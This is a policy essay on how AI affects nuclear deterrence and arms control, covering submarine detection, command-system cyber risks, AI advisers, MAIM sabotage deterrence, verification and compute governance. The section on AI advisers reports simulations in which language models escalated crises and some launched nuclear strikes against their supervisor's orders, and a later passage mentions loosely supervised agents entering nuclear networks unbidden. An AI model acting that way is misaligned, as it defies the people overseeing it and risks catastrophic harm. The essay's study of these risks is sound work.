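AI could help searchers pick out faint signals in huge amounts of sensor data. To see how reliable the search would have to be, suppose a state has eight missile submarines at sea and an opponent finds each one independently with probability *q*. The chance of finding all eight is *q*⁸, which is 0.4 per cent when *q* is 0.5 and 66 per cent when *q* is 0.95. Even in the second case, if the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine it finds, the chance of destroying all eight is only 44 per cent. One surviving submarine could be enough for devastating retaliation, since an American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

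The assumption of independence may be badly wrong. A sensor that detects a flaw in one design could expose every submarine of that design, and so could stolen patrol orders. Suppose one such cause is equally likely to expose all eight submarines or none. Each submarine still faces a 50 per cent risk, but the chance of losing all eight rises from 0.4 per cent to 50 per cent. Independence can also fail in the defender's favour. The loss of one submarine might warn the others, and searchers who concentrate on one area have fewer sensors for the rest.

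Pruet and colleagues point to long-running efforts to use AI to separate the magnetic traces of submarines from background noise and to combine several kinds of signal. Fetter and Sankaran think the physics still strongly favours the submarine. Its magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects it only ten times farther away. Ordinary sensors might find a magnetically quiet submarine at a few hundred metres. One of the most sensitive existing types might reach a few kilometres, and the theoretical limit is about ten kilometres. Natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field are also far larger than the submarine's signal.

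These ranges are tiny compared with the ocean. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. With a detection range of 5 kilometres, continuous coverage would take millions of floating sensors. Sweeping the area just once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft in constant flight, roughly as many as the commercial aircraft in the air at any moment. Fetter and Sankaran also argue that radar satellites could not find submarines by the waves they make, because a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves on the surface.

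Sensitive magnetic sensors would be more useful in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, or for following a submarine that searchers had already found. But an underwater drone would need nuclear power to keep up with the submarine, which could also release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

Better AI can filter noise but cannot change how quickly a magnetic field weakens with distance. However, the American figures describe a case that favors the hider. A submarine that must pass through a few straits to reach the open ocean is easier to find. A state with only one submarine at sea has no others to fall back on, so the chance of losing its whole force at sea is *q*. The historical record is also less reassuring than the physics, since Lieber and Press report that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during periods of the Cold War.

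### Finding mobile missiles

Missiles on trucks lack the concealment that the ocean gives submarines, but watching a large country continuously is difficult. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land for only about 30 per cent of all hours. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

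Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, and each one has become much cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that building 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each. But each small satellite covers only about a hundredth as much ground, so matching the coverage of one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones. They would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, not much less than the roughly $1 billion cost of adding one large satellite to the 2007 design. The main gain is that a larger number of satellites can pass over a given place more often.

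A computer then has to tell the launchers from ordinary vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program which mistakes other vehicles for launchers 0.01 per cent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. Adding a second sensor with equally rare and independent errors would reduce the false targets to one for every 100 launchers. However, a good disguise makes the errors less independent. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like a common articulated lorry, and using more cameras would not have helped to identify it.

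Some of this evidence about AI is old. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program that was right 25 per cent of the time after a change of viewing angle but reported 90 per cent success. Reports of that test date from 2021, and current models are much more capable. But searchers can train even a better model only on what they see in peacetime, and an opponent may save its best decoys for war. In 1991 the American Patriot missile-defence system needed 11 software changes because Iraqi missiles broke up in flight in ways its designers had not expected. A disarming nuclear strike would allow no such corrections. AI also helps the hider, for example by generating hundreds of false radio transmissions for every real one.

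### Attacks on command systems

An attacker might not need to destroy nuclear weapons if it could stop orders from reaching them. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that improved accuracy and sensing have made command and communications systems especially vulnerable. An attacker might also use cyberattacks against these systems. In the 1990s the US Defense Department found an electronic back door that an intruder could have used to send launch orders to American missile submarines. In 2007 Israel reportedly hacked Syrian air defences so that its aircraft could bomb a nuclear reactor.

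AI models now find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply, as the attacks on Firefox showed. Attacking nuclear command is harder because the attacker can rarely test the attack on the real system and cannot be sure that the defender hasn't fixed the flaw. Fetter and Sankaran therefore doubt that cyber weapons would make a preventive nuclear strike much more tempting. A state that had already decided to strike might still use them to try to reduce retaliation.

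Misunderstanding may be a greater danger than a successful attack. A hacker who enters a command network to gather information looks much like one preparing to disable it. Some systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In a war over Taiwan, China might blind American early-warning satellites to protect its conventional missiles, and Washington might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. AI agents working with little supervision could add to this risk if they entered a nuclear network that nobody had told them to attack.

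Technology can also make command systems safer. Hundreds of small satellites could replace the few big ones that now carry warnings and orders. An enemy could not easily destroy them all, and the owner could quickly launch more. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before anyone else does.

### Less time to decide and advice from AI

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. Leaders who fear losing their weapons might have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles land. AI could give them more time by analysing warnings faster, or less time if both sides use the faster analysis to prepare faster attacks. According to Pruet and colleagues, a state's belief that it has time to respond is stabilising.

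The US military is already connecting AI to this work. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI "integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large streams of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that uses AI to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. One of the strategy's five lines of effort integrates nuclear command. AI may therefore influence what a leader believes is happening, though none of this means that it decides whether to launch.

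Even excellent warning systems produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000 and that the system gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. An alarm then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to about 9 per cent, so ten alarms in eleven are still false. But officers who have rarely seen the improved system fail may trust it far more than a 9 per cent chance warrants. Daryl Kimball warns of this "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026). He also fears that leaders will choose from a list of AI-generated options and overlook better ones.

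Experiments with AI advisers give some reason for concern. Fujimoto and Benz report two sets of simulated crises in which language models played national decision-makers. In the first (2024), all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The second (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

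The models in these experiments are at least a year old, and models in an invented crisis may behave differently from a carefully tested adviser. The simulations provide little evidence of how a president would use the advice, but they do show that reasoning ability alone doesn't make a model cautious. An American and Chinese commitment to human control over nuclear use addresses the launch decision but doesn't prevent bad AI advice from influencing it.

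### Deterring a bid for AI dominance by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the race to build AI could itself start a war. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage its AI projects first, through anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) and argues that the threat of sabotage would deter states from bidding for AI dominance.

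The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Their main example of a line that should provoke sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. To make the threat more predictable, they want states to agree on a ladder of increasingly serious responses, discuss where the lines are and let others inspect their data centres. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them.

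To deter a rival from building superintelligence, a state has to know when the rival is close to success. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are visible but poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm could matter just as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. Arnold also notes that work spread across many laboratories is hard to watch, and that spies who monitor a rival's progress can steal its methods too. A state that fears missing a breakthrough may attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, may attack first.

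Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections would improve that information. This is fair, but MAIM needs the information early, before rivals have agreed to inspections. The proposed line would also be hard to observe. In 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's research with the company's cooperation, yet its estimate of the acceleration was still very uncertain. A foreign intelligence service would have no such access when judging how much of the research AI was doing.

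An intelligence recursion would be harder to detect if it happened quickly. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Sabotage could work in that time, but only if the rival detects that the recursion has started.

**Attribution.** In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that victims would reliably know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That works for simple prevention, but they also want mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim may not know which state objects or what it should stop doing. It may also blame the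 wrong country or mistake the attack for an ordinary technical failure.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing, because the state would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or had it sabotaged, and so might as well try. Let *G* be the gain from winning the race, *s* the probability that sabotage stops the project, and *C* any extra damage the sabotage causes. Racing is better on average than giving up if (1 − *s*)*G* is greater than *sC*. When *C* is zero, racing is better unless sabotage is certain to work. When *C* equals *G*, sabotage has to work more than half the time to deter.

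A state that relies on this threat must therefore be ready to do more than stop the project. It could, for example, destroy data centres worth billions of dollars, but a larger attack is more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the race, because a rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and might choose safer methods. They compare the policy to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

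The case for sabotage also assumes that AI would bring a sudden and decisive advantage. In Pruet and colleagues' comparison, a lagging state would lose more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but it has a much stronger reason to attack if a small lead could quickly become decisive. Because physical limits make submarines hard to find, AI is less likely to suddenly remove a major power's ability to retaliate, although new cyber weapons or missile defences might still do so.

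Researchers at RAND have proposed almost the opposite of MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. Both RAND and the proponents of MAIM can draw on the Cold War, when protected missiles and exposed cities together made a first strike unattractive. The RAND researchers want to protect AI projects, as missiles were protected, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep them exposed, more as cities were. If nuclear forces can still retaliate, a state can survive losing the AI race, and protecting AI projects gives everyone less reason to attack. But if AI could make those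 forces useless, protecting AI projects might leave a frightened rival with no option short of a major attack.

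## What makes a technology possible to limit by agreement

Rivals who fear each other's weapons can try to agree on limits instead of threatening to destroy them. Both sides would save money and run less risk of war, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because it is hard for an inspection to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping the agreement without revealing so much that it helps the other side attack. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to strike it.

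### The transparency dilemma

A state that keeps its promises could prove it by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating alone cannot explain why such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can endanger even an honest state. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the two sides would have avoided war if Iraq could have proved its compliance without endangering Saddam. That is a strong claim, since Iraq planned to restart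 its programmes once sanctions ended and might have resisted permanent inspection anyway.

Their mathematical model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors catch it if it hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the state loses when the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of the programme. Suppose *S* is 4, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.4. If the programme has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors need a 25 per cent chance of catching it, rising to 83 per cent if the chance of success is 40 per cent.

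There is also an upper limit on monitoring, beyond which the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the deal. If that limit were 50 per cent in this example, the two sides could ban the slower programme but not the faster one. Sometimes spies and satellites can do all the monitoring an agreement needs, so no state has to admit inspectors.

The two sides in the nuclear test ban talks could not agree on how much inspection to allow. The American and British governments acknowledged in a 1962 statement, quoted in a State Department *Editorial Note*, that distant instruments could record an underground explosion but often could not distinguish it from an earthquake. Someone would therefore have to visit the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and called any more tantamount to spying, according to the State Department's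 *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Western side had first asked for about twenty and had come down to seven by April 1963, as President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan reminded him in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

The difference between three and seven inspections was technically significant, but neither number offered certainty. If instruments left 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests, three inspections chosen at random would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would do better. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

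The governments also disagreed about the order of negotiation. Moscow wanted to settle the number of inspections first and work out the procedures later, while Washington and London wanted the reverse. Moscow also believed that an American negotiator had privately offered two to four inspections, although he insisted he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

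### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make this dilemma much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), attribute the difference to two features. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military version differs in appearance, manufacture or place of deployment, and on how quickly a civilian version could be converted. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs closer monitoring.

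Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector sees that is unrelated to the treaty. Inspecting a drone factory could expose trade secrets and weaknesses in many other drones, while inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about an army's tanks.

The two features give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe call the last one in the table the "dead zone", because a treaty there needs inspections so close that they reveal too much.

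| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Expected result | Examples | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Few obstacles | Long-range missiles since 1970 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Agreements that rely on outside observation or restricted inspections | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Agreements with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | 6 | 3 |
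| Hard to tell apart | High | Almost no agreements | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space weapons since 1970 | 5 | 1 |

To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or a vehicle for weapons since the industrial revolution. They drew candidates from existing lists, including Krepinevich's list of military revolutions, and checked them against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They wrote a case study of each of the resulting 24 technologies, rated both features as high or low, and searched negotiation records for concerns about detection or espionage. Five technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes. They judge that 23 of these strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

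The totals in the table suggest that distinguishability matters more than integration. Some agreement followed in all 18 episodes where outsiders could easily tell the uses apart, but in only 4 of the other 11. In those 18 episodes, integration affected how states monitored an agreement but not whether they made one. Britain, for example, accepted limits on battleships between the world wars because spies could watch the shipyards. It refused inspections of its land and air forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how depleted its stocks of war material were.

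The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but has no system for checking compliance. States can evidently sign a ban they cannot verify, though it may not reassure anyone. Three of the successful agreements, on airships, railway guns and torpedoes, were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. No agreements limited early firearms or hypersonic vehicles, but Vaynman and Volpe think other factors made limits unattractive. Motor vehicles are also weak evidence, because the study records that governments considered limits on drones, cyber weapons and space weapons, but not on cars and lorries.

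Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies already knowing how the negotiations had ended, which could have influenced borderline ratings. Technologies that changed category, such as spacecraft, offer better evidence. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. Two later rounds of talks also failed. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

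### Missiles, nuclear technology, chips and AI

Long-range missiles have been among the easiest technologies to limit since about 1970. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the space programme and the missile force shared boosters and launch facilities. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 because Moscow rejected the inspections that Washington thought necessary. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. Both probably helped, because satellites are more useful for monitoring when the two kinds of rocket look different.

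Smaller missiles on mobile launchers were harder to monitor. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they could not accept these themselves. They proposed limited visits and a sensor at a missile factory instead. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

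Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but the technology has few uses overall. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear power. They raised no wider military risk, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore allowed civilian production of fissile material under safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection that checks for diversion to weapons.

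The online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (2023) rates semiconductors as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which puts them in the dead zone. The same kind of chip can work in a missile or a car, and inspectors would have to go almost everywhere to follow every chip to its user. But Vaynman and Volpe left chips and other components out of their main study because a chip is not a weapon by itself. They add that states have never seriously considered a treaty to limit such components, and that rivals would gain little from restraint. The lack of a treaty therefore does not show that verification was the obstacle.

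AI has the same two problems, and Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control it by treaty will fail. The same model can write commercial software and help plan a cyberattack. To learn more, inspectors would need access to the system itself, which could expose other military and commercial systems built on similar methods. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting how states use AI instead of which systems they possess, but other states could then respond only after the harm is done.

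### Would monitoring large computing clusters help?

The prediction for AI assumes that a treaty has to separate military AI from civilian AI. A rule could instead cover every training run above a certain size, so inspectors would need to measure the run but not determine what the model was for. Large runs need thousands of advanced chips, with power and cooling to match, so their sites are hard to hide. However, the rule would restrict civilian developers as much as armies.

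Large AI clusters avoid much of the problem of telling uses apart, so they seem closer to warships than most AI does. The problem of integration remains, because a single cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Large clusters also lack the warship's main advantage for arms control, which is that outsiders can see its guns. A satellite photograph does not show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

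Daley examines a possible agreement between the United States and China that would give each side warning of what the other was building, without capping AI. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run on covered chips that used more than an agreed amount of compute, and would ban undeclared or unmonitored runs. National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not alter unnoticed. A secretariat run by both governments would check the records and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong.

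| What the monitors need to know | Where the evidence would come from | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How many covered chips there are, and where | Inventories from operators, compared with outside monitoring | How fast the country could mobilise computing power |
| How much the chips are working | Records from developers and cloud companies | The rhythm of a developer's experiments, and any breakdowns and bottlenecks |
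| Whether a run crossed the limit | Details of the run, and a visit if the records look wrong | How the developer trains its models, and which sites do national security work |

Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control. One is that the evidence of compliance is often in the same records as the secrets, as the table suggests. He therefore wants monitoring systems that can separate the two and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept. The factory sensor of 1987 did something similar for missiles. Cryptographic methods might allow a chip to prove how much work it had done without revealing what it was, but Daley considers it unproven that they would hold up against a determined state.

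He also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. An AI system that finds undeclared training runs can also work out a rival's plans by combining harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. AI systems five years from now may extract more from the records handed over today. A cautious government will therefore offer less data, and its rival will then demand more access to compensate.

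Finally, science alone cannot settle how much verification is enough. In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how well this would work in practice, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise choose assumptions that make every imaginable way of hiding a training run look workable. Daley proposes that both countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the later comprehensive test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

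A single training run can also finish too quickly for monitors to catch it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to pause AI development. Its examples of possible limits include clusters able to do 10²⁰ operations a second and training runs of 10²⁵ operations. A cluster at the first limit, working at full speed, would reach the second in about 28 hours. Real runs take longer because they use chips less efficiently, but monitors who read the records once a month would still learn of such a run long after someone could have copied the finished model. A much higher limit would give them more time but leave smaller runs unmonitored.

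### What would a treaty count?

Missile treaties limit the number of launchers and warheads, and the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited tonnage. These units measure military power imperfectly, but what counts as a launcher does not change during the life of the treaty. There is no agreed unit for measuring the ability of AI systems.

Training compute is the easiest candidate to measure, but the abilities that a given amount can produce change over time. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a training run at the limit would after three years produce a model that originally required eight times as much compute. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run by calculating for longer when they answer. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the limit, using tests of what models can do. The European Commission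 can already do this under the EU's AI Act. Between rival states, however, each revision could lead to renegotiation of the original agreement.

Test scores measure ability more directly, but they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent by 2023. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every answer would not score much above 93 per cent. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. A treaty limit set in MMLU points would soon have failed to distinguish strong models from far stronger ones.

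In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Eight days later his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on limits to AI's abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

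To calculate perplexity, a developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability *p* it assigned to each correct next word fragment. The loss *L* is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perfect prediction gives a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Between these two points, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

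Such small differences can matter a great deal, so everyone would have to measure them in the same way, which they don't do at present. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and pointed out that each developer tests its models on its own private code. A company with repetitive code would get better scores from an equally good model. Testing every model on the same text would solve this, but developers could train their models on that text if it were public. If it were secret, an outside body would have to run the test on unreleased models, and negotiators would again have to decide how much access to allow.

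Kaplan also objected that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability because of later training. A limit on perplexity would treat the two as equal. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they reward a model for successful answers, and Kaplan thinks this may be the more dangerous path. This is a serious objection to any treaty based on perplexity alone, but perplexity could still trigger closer examination, as an unexplained tremor would have triggered a visit under the proposed test ban.

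Both companies gave up some secrecy by publishing their figures. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures showed competitors where it stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI's two essays named no outside body to check the figures, whereas Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

### Does political interest matter more?

Some critics think verification is a secondary issue. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it, and that these opposed aims make meaningful agreements impossible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more modest point that the ability to enforce a deal matters only once both sides are open to one.

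Rivals can reach an agreement even when their aims differ. *The purposes of arms control* (2018) finds that successful treaties served several purposes at once, including a country's pursuit of an advantage over its opponent. Coe and Vaynman add that even hostile states would gain by reaching the same balance of power at lower cost. They also think that domestic opponents of agreements are powerful largely because no safe level of inspection would satisfy them. States have made agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks.

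During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on different technologies at the same time, with different results. In June 1979 they signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stuck over verification. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles but again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. General hostility cannot explain why they reached agreement on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. Besides the difficulty of verification, each side may have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than it wanted the missiles.

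Even when the technology is favourable, agreement also depends on politics. Silos are as easy to count as they were in the 1970s, yet New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Politics can also change how dangerous inspections seem. Before the 1987 treaty, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them.

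Daley accepts that his proposed AI agreement depends on a political condition that monitoring cannot create: both governments must expect to keep catching up with each other, as AI developers have so far. Each then has more to gain from a warning than from hiding its own work. A government that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would weaken its own position by declaring its training runs.

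## International control of nuclear weapons, and proposals to copy it for AI

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up that monopoly. The offer failed, and governments later tried two less ambitious designs. Proposals for international control of AI usually borrow from one of these three. Under international ownership, the design offered in 1946, a world authority owns the dangerous materials and plants, and no state may run its own. Under a bargain of renunciation, most states promise not to build the weapon and accept inspections in return for help with civilian uses. Limits between rivals apply only to states that already have the weapon, which agree on maximum numbers and check each other's compliance.

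### International ownership: the plans of 1946

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer leading its consultants, finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946. In it, the committee rejected a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors. It argued that civilian and military nuclear work overlap so much that only a country's good faith would keep its plants peaceful, and that its neighbours would know this. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments and understand the science as well as the operators did. The committee doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as police.

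The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material, and would do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could still do other research and run less dangerous reactors under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because only the authority could legally own an enrichment plant. An inspector who found a government running one would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so a state that seized the ones on its territory would gain no great advantage and would warn the others by doing so.

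The plan had a technical weakness. The committee hoped to supply reactors with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations, say that this is not technically possible. They are right about plutonium. Low-enriched uranium comes closer because it can't be used directly in a bomb, but an enrichment plant can bring it to weapons grade.

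President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the plan's international authority but changed other parts. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days after Baruch's presentation.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
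|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns them | The authority runs dangerous plants and oversees ore supplies, but private firms may mine and refine | States keep them |
| Violations | Seizing a plant warns other states, which can then respond | Swift punishment that no great power can veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages, on a schedule to be negotiated | The United States disposes of them once the control system works | The United States destroys them within three months |

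Baruch cared most about the veto. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that punishment lay "at the very heart of our present security system" and that no great power should be able to block it. Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the veto didn't matter, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council.

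Wallace's objection to the order of the steps was stronger. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs. Wallace said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The earlier plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, had also made raw materials the authority's first job. It reassured Americans that if the plan collapsed before it was complete, the bomb plants would still be on their soil and they would keep their advantage. A more conciliatory negotiator than Baruch would therefore have had the same problem. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have taken the risk, by disarming before anyone had inspected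 the Soviet Union.

Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Moscow adjusted its position during the talks. A scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but placed them within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

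Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army. Inspections could have shown American bomber crews where Soviet plants were. The talks also risked revealing how few bombs the United States had (13 at the end of 1947).

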